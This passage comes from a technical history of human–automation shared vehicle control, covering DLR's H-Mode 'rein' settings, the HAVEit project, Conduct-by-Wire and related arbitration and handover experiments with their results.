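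Drivers failed to feel the resistance that was supposed to tell them continuously that urgency was rising, even though it was the part of the design closest to the steady contact of reins. A later model, in Kelsch's *Zur Entscheidungskonvergenz in kognitiven Systemen*, offers one way to think about this. It describes the coupling between two partners as the strength of one partner's signal multiplied by the attention the other gives it. If a signal has a strength of 0.2 on a scale up to 1 and a busy driver gives it an attention of 0.3, the coupling is only 0.06. A double tick works better because it is strong and sudden enough to attract attention by itself.

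After training, the participants rated the system as more useful and easier to understand. Their rating of how controllable critical situations were fell slightly but stayed positive. Heesen and colleagues attribute the fall to participants learning that the automation briefly took control away from them during emergency manoeuvres. In the first runs, many had thought they were carrying out these manoeuvres themselves.

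The simulator may have contributed to this mistake, because a cabin that doesn't move gives little sense of braking. The finding still casts doubt on ratings of perceived control, since people felt more in control when they didn't know that the car had disconnected them. The high ratings show that drivers accepted the intervention, but not whether they could have corrected a wrong one.

### The interaction mediator

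By 2014, Flemisch was working with a group at RWTH Aachen University and the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, presents the group's more complete design. It has an "interaction mediator" with separate modules for different kinds of disagreement, and a third setting, secured rein, in which the driver can temporarily let go of the controls.

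The first module arbitrates over the mode, or how much of the driving each side does. The driver has the main authority to change it. The automation starts a change only when it can no longer handle the situation, and only towards less automation. But the module can delay a driver's request. If a driver in secured rein presses the button for tight rein without touching the controls, the car gives a warning and stays in secured rein, so that it doesn't hand control to a driver who isn't ready to steer.

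The second module arbitrates between manoeuvres. It gives each one a "valential", a score based on whether the manoeuvre is possible and on its advantages and disadvantages. Behind a slow lorry, the options might be to follow it or change to the left lane. In secured rein, the automation chooses the option with the highest score. In loose rein, the driver chooses by making a small steering or pedal movement, and the car projects the resulting path onto the driver's view of the road. The driver can then check that the path is the one they intended and correct it if it isn't. In tight rein, the automation infers the manoeuvre from how the driver is steering and assists with it.

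The third module adjusts the exact path and speed. A driver in loose rein who wants to stay further from a lorry can push slightly to the left, and the automation moves its target path within the lane.

The "coupling valve" combines the commands of driver and automation into one command for the vehicle. It works like a hydraulic valve, which can let more or less pressure through. In an example from Baltzer and colleagues, the automation provides 30% of the steering angle in an assisted mode, so if a bend requires 10 degrees at the steering wheel, the automation contributes 3 and the driver 7. In loose rein the shares are nearly reversed, and in secured rein the driver's share is zero.

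The valve can change the shares gradually. In DLR's earlier spring-like designs, a driver could always overcome the motor by pushing harder. With electronic steering, the valve can reduce the effect of the driver's input to zero, however hard they push.

### Interaction patterns

An interaction pattern is a reusable sequence of signals and interventions for a recurring situation. Kelsch takes the idea from design patterns, which originated in architecture as proven solutions to common problems. Designers can use the same pattern in different prototypes, and drivers have fewer sequences to learn.

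Baltzer and colleagues describe two patterns. In the first, as the car approaches an obstacle, the driver gets double ticks, then vibration and an increasing force away from the obstacle. If the driver still does nothing to improve the situation, the valve disconnects them and the automation brakes or swerves. The second pattern is a new version of DLR's virtual gravel pit, which can now end by disconnecting the driver. The driver gradually regains control as the car returns to the automation's target path.

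The timing of each step is a compromise, because warnings must come early enough to prevent an accident but not so early that drivers learn to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

Baltzer and colleagues tested the prototype with 20 people aged 19 to 34, who drove a simulated motorway with a side-stick. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their comfort with loose rein's division of control at 6.1 on average and their awareness of the current mode at 5.35. The researchers concluded that participants knew which mode they were in. But the awareness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.93, which is possible only if some were below the neutral midpoint of 4. Some participants were evidently unsure which of the three modes they were using, so mode confusion remained a risk.

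The researchers evaluated the mediator by asking for opinions and did not compare it with anything else. They wanted further experiments on how to disconnect a driver who is approaching another vehicle.

### Final authority in an emergency

In all these designs, a driver may keep doing something that the automation classes as dangerous. One argument for letting the driver override the automation is legal. The 1968 Vienna Convention, which Kelsch quotes, requires every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals", so it covers riders and cart drivers too. The driver may also know something that the sensors have not detected, which was NASA's reason for reducing the automation's resistance once a pilot has shown a clear and informed intention to continue. Finally, a driver who is responsible for the outcome needs a way to affect it.

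The main argument for letting the automation prevail is that, in the last second or two, a driver may not have time to assess the situation and choose a response. Drivers also tend to brake when only steering would help, and to hold the wheel tightly when the car starts to steer for them. This resistance may be a startle reaction rather than a decision.

In *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, Hesse, Schieben and colleagues tested this conflict with three DLR experiments for interactIVe, an EU project on driver assistance. An obstacle appeared so late that the driver could avoid it only by steering, and the car swerved automatically. In some conditions the driver was coupled and could steer against the swerve throughout, while in others the car decoupled them, so their steering had no effect at first. Most participants also experienced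 a false alarm, in which the car swerved for no reason. They counted as recovering if they kept the car within 0.85 metres of its original line.

| Experiment | Collision avoided, no automatic steering | Collision avoided, driver coupled | Collision avoided, driver decoupled | Recovered from false alarm, coupled | Recovered from false alarm, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | 0 of 10 | 12 of 30 | – | 10 of 30 | – |
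| Test track, 50 km/h (false alarm at 30 km/h) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Simulator, 100 km/h, with earlier recoupling | 0 of 15 | – | 37 of 42 | – | 0 of 42 |

In the test-track trials, the research car ignored the driver's steering for the first half second of a swerve. Over the next 0.3 seconds, the driver could regain control by steering against the swerve, and after that the car reconnected the driver's steering in any case. This gave the car enough time to avoid nearly every collision, but a false alarm could also carry it an average of 1.82 metres sideways in a lane 3.2 metres wide.

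In the first simulator experiment, drivers stayed coupled to the steering, but the motor applied up to 9.9 newton-metres of torque, far more than ordinary steering assistance. This prevented some collisions but did not resolve the conflict between driver and automation, because two thirds of the drivers could no longer control the car during a false alarm.

In the same experiment, a tick in the direction of the coming swerve seemed to help drivers recover from the false alarm. Six of the ten drivers who felt the tick recovered, compared with one of the ten who heard a beep. Hesse and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. In the final experiment, no driver recovered from a false alarm, whichever warning they received.

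That experiment used a more selective rule, returning control to drivers as soon as they turned the wheel more than 22 degrees against a swerve. The researchers chose this angle because drivers on the test track had turned the wheel less than that against justified swerves and more against false ones. Every driver passed the threshold in the false alarm, but only after about 0.7 seconds on average. At 100 km/h, the car had travelled some 19 metres by then and was heading out of the lane.

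The 22-degree pattern suggests that drivers can distinguish a justified intervention from a false one, and that a car can detect this from their steering. It is the closest these studies come to measuring the "informed intent" that NASA had left undefined. But the evidence arrives too late for the car to use. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2015), a journal article on the test-track experiment, also concludes that decoupling improved avoidance and made false manoeuvres harder to counteract.

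Whether decoupling is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the car swerves by mistake. On the test-track figures, decoupling prevents 14 collisions in 15 justified swerves and causes a lane departure in every false one. If leaving the lane does as much harm as hitting the obstacle, decoupling does more good than harm only when false swerves are at least slightly rarer than justified ones. If only one lane departure in ten causes comparable harm, the car can make about nine false swerves for each justified one. Even that limit is demanding, because such emergencies are rare and the system has to avoid mistakes during all the ordinary driving between them.

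These experiments did not involve drivers who insisted on a dangerous action after several seconds of warnings. Such a driver has had time to feel the ticks and the growing resistance, so continuing to push is better evidence that the action is deliberate. This strengthens the case for letting the driver win, especially as the sensors may be wrong. In the 2014 design, a driver who steers, brakes or accelerates hard against the automation in an emergency gets most of the control back, while a driver who does nothing to improve the situation loses it. But the automation decides what counts as an improvement, so a driver who swerves to avoid something it has not detected could still be disconnected.

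Automatic braking would avoid some of this conflict. On the test track, the swerve began 1.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 22 metres from the obstacle. A car braking hard from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres. The drivers could not have reacted in time, but an automatic brake could have stopped the car without taking the steering away from them. A false alarm would have slowed the car in its own lane, risking a rear-end collision but not one with oncoming traffic.

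At 100 km/h, the car travels 44 metres in the same 1.6 seconds but needs about 48 metres to stop. Braking alone would slow the car before impact but not prevent the collision, so the designer still has to choose between coupled and decoupled steering. Hesse and colleagues found no design that both avoided most collisions and let drivers keep control of the car during a false alarm. A decoupled system would therefore need extremely high reliability to meet the safety standard for car electronics. Hesse and colleagues also left open whether the driver's brake pedal should cancel an automatic swerve, whether the law allows a car to disconnect its driver, and who is at fault if an accident follows.

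## HAVEit, the three-level H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire, 2008 to 2016

HAVEit, short for Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport, was a European project that brought some of H-Mode's touch signals into a car that could steer and control its speed by itself. It ran from February 2008 to July 2011, overlapping with DLR's work on arbitration. According to *The HAVEit project* (Schieben, 2012), it had 17 partners from industry and research and a budget of 28 million euros, of which the EU provided 17 million. Continental Automotive led the project, and Volkswagen, Volvo Technology and DLR took part.

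The project's idea of "highly automated" driving came close to loose rein. Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Highly Automated Driving*, define it as driving in which the vehicle could technically do everything, but uses this ability in a way that keeps the driver "meaningfully involved". In June 2011 the partners showed seven vehicles on a Volvo test track in Borås, Sweden, as Electronic Specifier's *Highly Automated Driving Taking Shape* reported. eeNews Europe's *Highly automated driving takes shape* lists them:

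| Vehicle | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Passenger car | Automated help in roadworks, with their barriers, bollards and narrow lanes |
| Passenger car | Volkswagen's Temporary Auto Pilot for motorways |
| Truck | Automated driving in stop-and-go queues |
| Hybrid bus | Fuel-saving advice and preparation for the road ahead |
| Truck | Electronic "brake-by-wire" for open roads |
| Joint System car | Cooperation between driver and automation |
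| Architecture migration car | Electronics that keep working after a fault |

The last vehicle addressed system failures, which could be ignored in H-Mode's simulators. Most driver assistance at the time was "fail-silent", meaning that it switched itself off when something broke. This is acceptable only if the driver, rather than the car, is already steering.

The Joint System car is the one most closely related to H-Mode. Research institutes from Germany, France and Greece developed it before the others to try out the basic principles, and DLR installed the system in its research car, FASCar.

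### How the Joint System planned its driving

The car first chose a manoeuvre. One of its methods combined three options for speed (slow down, hold, accelerate) with three for position (left lane, same lane, right lane). To these nine manoeuvres the designers added a stop in the rightmost lane and full emergency braking. The software discarded the riskiest of the eleven, then rated the rest by a weighted sum of their scores for speed, comfort and fuel consumption.

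The weights set what Flemisch and colleagues call the "character" of the automation. In this invented example, the car is behind a lorry and the left lane is free. The first set of weights is 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for comfort and 0.2 for fuel, and the second swaps the speed and fuel weights.

| Manoeuvre | Speed | Comfort | Fuel | Total, speed first | Total, fuel first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
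| Change to the left lane | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The first set of weights favors overtaking, and the second favors keeping the car where it is. A driver in a hurry would therefore disagree much more often with a car using the second set, even though the sensors and the view of the road are the same.

Once it had a manoeuvre, the software planned a path under a strict rule: the car had to be able to stop within the stretch of road that it could see. Leaving aside any delay before the brakes act, the highest speed this allows is:

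speed = √(2 × deceleration × visible distance)

If the sensors have a range of 80 metres and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within that range from at most 31 metres per second, or about 110 km/h. At 130 km/h, the sensors would need a range of 109 metres.

To save computing time, the path planner always aimed for the middle of the chosen lane and never steered around an obstacle within it. If something was in the way, the car stopped unless the manoeuvre planner selected a lane change. A traffic cone sticking out slightly into the lane could therefore stop the car, while a driver would just move over by half a metre. Loose rein lets the driver make such small corrections without switching the automation off.

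### Choosing the level of automation

*Assisting drivers, saving lives*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the three levels HAVEit offered the driver. In the first, the driver drove, and assistance systems intervened only when needed. In the second, "semi-automated" level, the car controlled its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. In the third, it also steered.

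Software called the Mode Selection and Arbitration Unit worked out which levels were available and which was best, based on the driver's actions and alertness, the traffic, and whether the car's systems were working. Reiner Hoeger of Continental, who coordinated the project, told CORDIS that the system modelled its surroundings every half second and projected them two seconds ahead. If it could not handle what it predicted, it started to bring the driver back into the driving task. At 130 km/h a car covers 72 metres in two seconds, so a driver who had stopped paying attention would have had little time to respond.

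Accounts of the project differ slightly on who changed the automation level. Flemisch and colleagues write that the software triggered a transition whenever the current level was not the best one. Hoeger said the driver had to select every level by hand, because automatic changes could cause confusion. Both accounts can be right if the software only suggested or requested a level and the driver activated it, as Flemisch and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same paper.

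Handing over control took an "interlocked transition", or handshake, in which one side kept control until the other had confirmed that it was taking over. When the car asked the driver to take over, Schieben's slides give this sequence:

1. The car sounds an alarm and shows a visual warning.
2. It checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel and that the driver is paying attention.
3. If the driver does not react, it brings itself to a safe stop.

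The handshake guards against the kind of unrequested mode change that had caught out airline crews.

The car judged alertness by using a camera to follow the driver's eyes and gaze, and by monitoring how the person drove. Drowsy drivers, for example, wander more from side to side in their lane. But driving behavior provides less evidence as automation increases, because once the car steers, its position in the lane reflects the software and not the driver. CORDIS mentions steering corrections as evidence only for the two lower levels. At the highest level, the car had to rely mostly on the camera. H-Mode's designers hoped to keep some evidence from the driver's actions by having the driver hold and occasionally move the control.

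In New Electronics' *European project takes another step towards completely automated cars*, Hoeger explained that the monitoring was there to prevent misuse, including by people too tired to drive. Drivers might well have wanted to use the system that way, since tired drivers have the most to gain from automation, but they are also the least able to take over when it reaches its limits. A car that needs a backup driver can't resolve this conflict, so HAVEit alerted the driver and, if that failed, stopped the car.

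### What HAVEit took from H-Mode

The Joint System used H-Mode's touch signals on the steering wheel and accelerator. The driver felt continuous feedback about the path, ticks and double ticks for manoeuvres, and vibration for danger. The project also used DLR's theatre technique, in which a person plays the automation. The curtain was open, and that person's wheel and accelerator were mechanically linked to the driver's. Representatives of the car makers and suppliers played through the situations first, followed by outside users. Both projects used the same manoeuvre ratings, called valentials.

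Other important parts of HAVEit had a different origin. The fault-tolerant electronics built on an earlier EU project called SPARC, according to the project record on CORDIS. The driver chose a level by pressing a button, as the title of DLR's *Highly automated driving at the touch of a button* indicates, rather than by tightening or loosening their grip. At the highest level the car did all the steering, whereas a driver in DLR's 2008 loose rein still had to add some force in bends. HAVEit was therefore closer to conventional automation with a richer set of signals than to a horse and rider sharing the reins.

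The partners' vehicles also had to feel alike to drivers. Schieben's slides describe workshops and a simulator study that compared three prototypes for changing between levels, after which the partners agreed on a common scheme. One question was how the car should respond when a driver pushes the accelerator while the car is controlling its own speed. The push could mean "go faster for a moment", "go faster from now on" or "give me back control", and each partner could have interpreted it differently.

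### Sixteen drivers on a simulated motorway

The first test of handovers in HAVEit used a simulator at WIVW, a traffic research institute near Würzburg. Eight of the sixteen participants drove by hand throughout, and the other eight used high automation, in which the car steered and controlled its speed. They drove for 50 minutes on a two-lane motorway, following another vehicle most of the way. From time to time the road or traffic changed in a way the system could not manage, and the automated group had to take over.

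Flemisch and colleagues report no essential problems with these takeovers. Drivers reacted especially quickly when they knew the system's limits and could see them coming. Their driving after a takeover seemed no worse than that of the manual group, and no takeover led to a critical situation. But they reacted later than the manual drivers when something sudden happened that the system had not detected. The published summary gives no reaction times, so the size of the delay is unknown. Eight drivers are also too few to rule out a fairly common problem. Even if none of the eight has difficulty, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion extends to 37%.

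The participants found the system comfortable and easy to use, but they complained that they still had to pay attention. They said that if they had to do that anyway, they would rather drive than watch for situations that required them to take over. They knew that they might become drowsy or inattentive. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, because the automation took over the part of the job that kept people occupied and left them to monitor it.

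Flemisch and colleagues concluded that the system might be either too automated, leaving the driver too little to do, or not reliable enough, leaving the driver too much to watch for. Fixing the first problem means giving the driver more to do, which leads towards loose rein, while fixing the second means making the system reliable enough to ignore, which leads towards full automation. A newer version combined more driver involvement with more robust automation, and Flemisch and colleagues call its results "promising". They cite a 2010 project report by Flemisch and Schieben on simulator tests of the preliminary design. Because both things changed together, an improvement would not by itself show which change had helped.

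The drivers considered sounds more necessary than the display, and some never noticed the display. Relying on a screen to show the car's current level is therefore risky, even when drivers know they are in a test.

The researchers began cautiously in the vehicle itself, with a first version in FASCar that used simulated obstacles and satellite positioning instead of laser scanners and cameras. In *EU-project HAVEit Deliverable D41.3*, Temme, Hesse and colleagues (2010) reported tests of the Joint System in the car about a year before the project ended.

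### Stick or wheel

DLR and the Institute of Ergonomics at the Technical University of Munich collaborated on H-Mode as a separate project funded by the German Research Foundation, as Kienle, Damböck and Bubb acknowledge in *The ergonomic value of a bidirectional haptic interface*. One of the project's main questions was which control the driver should hold.

A side-stick moves sideways to steer and forwards or backwards to control speed, so the driver and the automation can exchange signals about both through one hand. With a wheel and pedals, the driver feels signals about steering through the hands and signals about speed through the foot, even when a manoeuvre involves both, such as pulling out and accelerating.

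A stick is less precise than a steering wheel. If a wheel turns 450 degrees in each direction, a stick moves only 20, and both cover the same range of steering, then one degree of the stick steers as much as 22.5 degrees of the wheel, so a small hand tremor has a much larger effect. Engineers can reduce the stick's sensitivity at high speed, and the automation can absorb some of the error, but the stick is likely to perform worst when the automation is helping the driver least.

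Kienle, Damböck and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an H-Mode for highly automated vehicles*, compared a wheel and pedals with several configurations of an active side-stick. They concluded that two-dimensional controls could potentially combine communication between driver and automation with "acceptable drivability". This modest claim was sensible, since the drivers had years of practice with a wheel. Later work in Munich found that assistance significantly improved driving with two-dimensional controls and seemed to reduce workload. Accelerations and vibrations had no demonstrable effect on performance. This eased one concern about using a stick in a moving vehicle, as NASA's small turbulence test had done for aircraft.

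The choice of control device remained open in the later prototypes. Baltzer and colleagues in Aachen describe three versions of the hardware: an active accelerator alone, an active accelerator with an active steering wheel, and an active side-stick. They used the side-stick in their simulator study.

### Tight, loose and secured rein

Secured rein was the main addition to the two settings that DLR had tested in 2008. The name comes from a rider who lays down the reins or fastens them to the saddle and leaves the horse to carry on. The Aachen prototype, H-Mode 2D 1.1, had these three settings:

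| | Tight rein | Loose rein | Secured rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the manoeuvre | Driver, by steering and accelerating | Driver, with a small movement of the control | Automation |
| Who keeps the car on its path | Mostly the driver, with light assisting forces | Mostly the automation | Automation |
| What the driver can adjust | Everything, directly | Position in the lane, speed, gap to the vehicle ahead | Preferred speed, on a touchscreen |
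| Colour of the displayed path | Light grey | Blue | Dark violet |
| Grip that selects it | Tight | Light | Hands off |

A "contact-analogue" head-up display projected the path so that it seemed to lie on the road. A touchscreen in front of the driver showed the current setting, with one symbol for the person and one for the automation. The system also signalled the driver with beeps of varying pitch and loudness.

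Drivers could always change the setting with a button. If they first switched on a function called "fluid transition", they could also change it with their grip. Pressure sensors in the stick measured how hard the driver was gripping, and a second type of sensor detected whether they were touching it. Relaxing the grip changed the setting from tight to loose rein, and letting go changed it to secured rein if that was available. Taking hold again lightly brought back loose rein, and a firm grip brought back tight rein. The driver had to squeeze harder to enter tight rein than to stay in it, so that they didn't have to keep up a strong grip for the whole journey.

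This is the firm grip that NASA had suggested in 2003, now working in a car simulator. As NASA's team later recognised in aircraft, frightened people also hold on tightly, so a driver in loose rein who is startled by a horn might be given most of the steering without having decided to steer. The prototype reduced this risk by making the change gradual, but Baltzer and colleagues still wanted experiments to determine how fast the change should be.

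The driver could see and feel the change. When they loosened their grip in tight rein, a faint arrow appeared on the screen and the stick began to vibrate slowly. A second arrow followed and the vibration quickened, ending in a short burst once loose rein was active. If either side broke off the change, the arrows disappeared in reverse order. But the prototype also used vibration to warn of an obstacle or the edge of the lane. DLR's 2008 design had reserved vibration for danger, so it always meant the same thing. In Aachen's version, a driver who relaxed their hand while drifting towards the edge could feel a vibration for either reason, and would have to look at the display to tell which.

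Secured rein, the setting in which the driver was least involved in driving, was available only on a "secure lane", a specially certified stretch of road without surprises such as unexpected roadworks. If the lane was about to end, the car had to get the driver's hands back on the control. Baltzer and colleagues used a warning sound and a message for this, because touch, H-Mode's main channel, does not work when the driver's hands are off the control.

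Secured rein may leave little of the original H-metaphor. The 2003 memorandum called for continuous physical contact and reserved operation without a person for abnormal conditions, whereas secured rein makes such operation normal, if temporary. It gives drivers a real break, which loose rein does not, but it also brings back the takeover problem that H-Mode was meant to avoid. Baltzer and colleagues limited this problem by borrowing from HAVEit, which had itself drawn on H-Mode. Their software for changing settings extended HAVEit's mode selection unit, and its diagram includes transitions for a distracted or drowsy driver, an emergency brake and a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

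The three settings differ in which tasks the driver gives up, as well as in how much control the driver keeps. From tight to loose rein the driver gives up most of the steering but still chooses the manoeuvre, and from loose to secured rein the driver gives up that choice too. Outsiders came to see the settings as points on one scale, which is a convenient summary. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) describes a range from 100% human to 100% machine control, with the three reins in between.

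### Twenty drivers try the three settings

Ten women and ten men took part in the Aachen evaluation, each for two hours. They filled in a questionnaire and then used the theatre technique to help design the system. Afterwards they drove the prototype twice, with ten minutes of training in between, and always started in tight rein.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of the transitions at 5.3 on average. The standard deviation was wide, at 1.75, so a few people must have found them hard to follow. The timing of the transitions scored 3.95, where 1 meant too late, 4 about right and 7 too early. The standard deviation was only 0.76, so most ratings must have been close to 4 rather than split between the extremes. Steering during lane changes scored 5.63.

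The researchers had not expected participants to find the division of control most comfortable in loose rein. Participants who commented aloud as they drove said that loose rein felt safer than tight rein, and that they enjoyed having more to do than in secured rein. Most pilots in NASA's 24-pilot experiment also preferred to share the work, and HAVEit's drivers had similarly complained about watching without acting.

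There are reasons to treat this ranking with caution. The participants' average age was 24.5, and younger people may take more readily to a stick that resembles a games controller. Secured rein is most attractive to a driver with something else to do, but Baltzer and colleagues describe no such task in the test. The same people might have ranked the settings differently if they had been driving home on an empty road with emails to answer. The session was also too short for boredom to set in, so it is weak evidence of whether drivers would still enjoy choosing lanes after a month of commuting.

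### Why loose rein changed its label

In the first car prototypes and in HAVEit, "highly automated" meant that the car did most of the driving and the driver stayed involved. Loose rein fitted this description. In 2012 a group that included Flemisch, convened by BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, published definitions that changed the term's meaning. In Petermeijer's (2016) summary, a highly automated car drives itself most of the time, and the driver has to intervene when prompted but no longer has to watch the road continuously. A system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision is only "partially automated".

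The old label was too strong under these definitions, because a driver in loose rein chooses the manoeuvres, keeps a hand on the control and has to follow the traffic. The car's ability had not changed, but the new terms classified systems by what the driver was allowed to stop doing.

The terminology in the H-Mode papers changed gradually. Baltzer and colleagues (2014) called loose rein "partially/highly automated" in their description but "highly automated" in their questions to participants. They called secured rein "highly automated" or "temporarily fully automated". The subtitle of *H-Mode*, a handbook chapter by Altendorf, Baltzer and colleagues (2016), refers to "partially and highly automated vehicles".

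Terms were also inconsistent elsewhere in the field. Volkswagen called its Temporary Auto Pilot "semi-automatic" because the driver had to monitor it, according to Autozine's *Volkswagen presents Temporary Auto Pilot* (2011). On HAVEit's scale, "semi-automated" meant that the car controlled only its speed. Anyone comparing experiments from these years has to check what the driver did, because similar labels described different systems.

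The most common scale of driving automation today, from the engineering association SAE, runs from level 0 to level 5. Driver control assistance systems count as level 2 under the international rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. These systems support but do not replace the driver, who must supervise both the system and the road. Loose rein fits level 2, but secured rein would need at least level 3 because the driver may stop following the road for a time.

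The scale still does not capture what is distinctive about H-Mode, which is how driver and car communicate while they share the task. The levels describe how much the driver must supervise. A car that lets the driver steer together with the automation and a car that switches its automated steering off as soon as the driver turns the wheel can therefore both be level 2.

### Conduct-by-Wire

Conduct-by-Wire, a system from the Technical University of Darmstadt, also keeps the driver involved, but by having them order manoeuvres. Hermann Winner and Stephan Hakuli presented the idea in 2006. The system transmits the driver's input electronically, as steer-by-wire does, but the input is an instruction such as "change to the left lane" rather than a steering wheel angle. The automation then steers, accelerates and brakes.

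This requires a fixed vocabulary, so the Darmstadt researchers drew up a catalogue of manoeuvres and checked whether it was adequate. They also compared interfaces for giving the orders, and in 2012 presented a new one, pieDrive. Unlike a steering wheel, which has no list to choose from, a catalogue must cover everything a driver might reasonably want and still be short enough for the driver to find the right entry in traffic.

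Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues (2014), in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*, treat Conduct-by-Wire and H-Mode as two applications of one framework that differ in the layers of driving the person and automation share. In Conduct-by-Wire they cooperate mainly on the choice of manoeuvre, while in H-Mode they cooperate on both the manoeuvre and moment-to-moment control, through an active control device. Pilot studies found good performance and acceptance for both systems. However, a driver can like a system without being ready to take over from it, so it is more important to compare the two on readiness to take over than on acceptance.

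Conduct-by-Wire has a precedent in the airliner cockpits that first prompted the H-metaphor, where pilots could dial in a new heading or altitude and let the autopilot fly it. Conduct-by-Wire commands cover the next few seconds, so a driver notices a wrong one quickly, whereas a mistyped waypoint in an airliner might not matter until much later.

### Overtaking a lorry in both systems

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway comes up behind a lorry doing 80. The driver pulls out 50 metres behind the 16-metre lorry and returns to the lane once the car is 50 metres ahead. Including its own length of 4 metres, the car has to gain 120 metres on the lorry at a closing speed of 8.3 metres per second. The manoeuvre takes about 14 seconds and 440 metres of road.

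| Stage | H-Mode in loose rein | Conduct-by-Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the lorry | The displayed path leads up behind the lorry. The driver rests a hand on the stick. | The car prepares to follow the lorry. The driver decides whether to overtake. |
| Pulling out | The driver moves the stick slightly to the left, sees the path swing into the left lane and checks that this is what they meant. | The driver orders a lane change to the left. |
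| Alongside | The driver feels the steering through the stick and can push for more room or more speed. | The automation drives, and the driver watches. |
| Returning | The driver moves the stick slightly to the right. | The driver orders a lane change to the right. |

H-Mode's other settings divide the work differently. In tight rein, the driver steers out and back with light help from the motor. In secured rein, the automation may overtake without being asked if it has enough reliable information, and the driver only sees the path on the display.

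In both systems, the driver makes two decisions and the automation does nearly all the steering. The systems differ in what the driver can do between those decisions. If the lorry sways towards the lane marking, a driver in loose rein can press the stick to the left and move the car over by 30 centimetres. A Conduct-by-Wire driver can do this only if the interface includes a command for it, and otherwise has to trust the automation or abandon the manoeuvre.

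The order is unambiguous, whereas in loose rein the same push to the left can mean "a little more room" or "change lanes", depending on its size and on the traffic, and the automation may carry out the wrong one. Baltzer and colleagues added the projected path for this reason. It is a good safeguard if the driver looks at it before the car starts to change lanes.

A driver who changes their mind needs to be able to act quickly. A driver whose car has just begun to pull out might see another car in the mirror, coming up the left lane at 160 km/h and closing at 14 metres per second. With a hand on the stick, the driver can push back at once. If finding and giving the opposite order takes one second longer, the other car will be 14 metres closer by the time the driver's car responds. An interface that always keeps "cancel" in the same place might cut that delay, but "cancel" would have to be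 as easy to find as a stick the driver is already holding.

If the automation fails halfway across the lane, the H-Mode driver is already holding a control and has felt the car's last movement through it. In DLR's 2008 failure test, the drivers in that position were the ones who stayed on the road. The Conduct-by-Wire driver knows equally well which manoeuvre the car was carrying out, having ordered it a few seconds earlier, but has to take hold of a control before steering.

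## Design principles drawn from the work, 2007 to 2019

While building their prototypes, Flemisch and his colleagues worked out principles for any vehicle that a person and a machine drive together. They published these in concept papers that included few experiments. The prototypes show that engineers can follow the principles. Testing whether this makes driving safer would require comparing a car that follows a principle with a similar car that doesn't, which researchers have rarely done.

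### The automation spectrum

Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*, place vehicles on a line from fully manual to fully automated. A vehicle's position depends on how much of the control the automation has. The line has four regions beyond manual driving:

| Region | Automation's part in control | Example in 2008 |
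|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Small | Lane-departure warning |
| Semi-automated | About half | Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering |
| Highly automated | More than half, with the person still actively involved | Airbus A320, or a car with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping |
| Fully automated | All | Cybercars, whose passengers only choose the destination |

Flemisch and colleagues used a single-line scale because it is easier to explain than the older, more detailed ones. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension, the stage of the task that the machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting.

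The line can describe either a vehicle's current level of automation or the highest level it can reach. A highly automated car is at the manual end in the first sense whenever its driver switches off all the automation.

A single line also hides differences between vehicles. Adaptive cruise control does all of the speed control and none of the steering. A car with motors that supplied half the effort for both would be at the same point on the line, but its driver would have a very different job. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that the spectrum is strongly simplified. For handovers, where timing matters, they used diagrams that show each step in order.

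In DLR's 2008 simulator test of four settings on the automation spectrum, the ten drivers had more attention to spare at each step up in automation. This supports the order of those four settings but does not show that one number can rank vehicles that automate different tasks.

### Inner and outer compatibility

Flemisch and colleagues compare compatibility between people and machines to a plug and a socket, which have different shapes but fit together. Outer compatibility is the fit between the machine's controls and signals and the person's eyes, ears and hands. Inner compatibility is the fit between how the machine works and how the person thinks about the task.

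They describe overall compatibility as the product of the two, so a car needs enough of both. The driver has to be able to feel the signal that announces the car's plan and make sense of the plan itself, because neither helps without the other.

Drivers noticed the double tick of DLR's active accelerator pedal but mostly missed its gradual resistance, so outer compatibility was good for the first signal and bad for the second. The study directly tested whether signals reach the driver, but it had only six participants.

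To achieve inner compatibility, DLR organised its software much like a driver's task. The software plans a route, chooses a manoeuvre, works out a path for the next few seconds and then steers along it. Drivers would recognise the manoeuvres, such as "follow right lane". Because a lane change is a separate option in the software, the car can suggest one or go along with the driver's.

A lane-keeping system that tracks only the centre of its lane fails this test because it treats a lane change as an error. Griffiths and Gillespie's steering motor had a similar fault, as it could not detect obstacles. According to Abbink and colleagues, drivers hit more obstacles and had to work harder with the motor's help than without it.

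Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a lane-keeping system that could switch its target to the next lane. The timing of the switch depended on the surroundings and the force of the driver's hands. To the driver, changing lanes felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator made the hill less steep. In an experiment, drivers changed lanes with little effort and kept the benefits of lane keeping. Together, the two results suggest that inner compatibility matters, but they come from separate experiments with different tasks, and neither was designed to test the principle.

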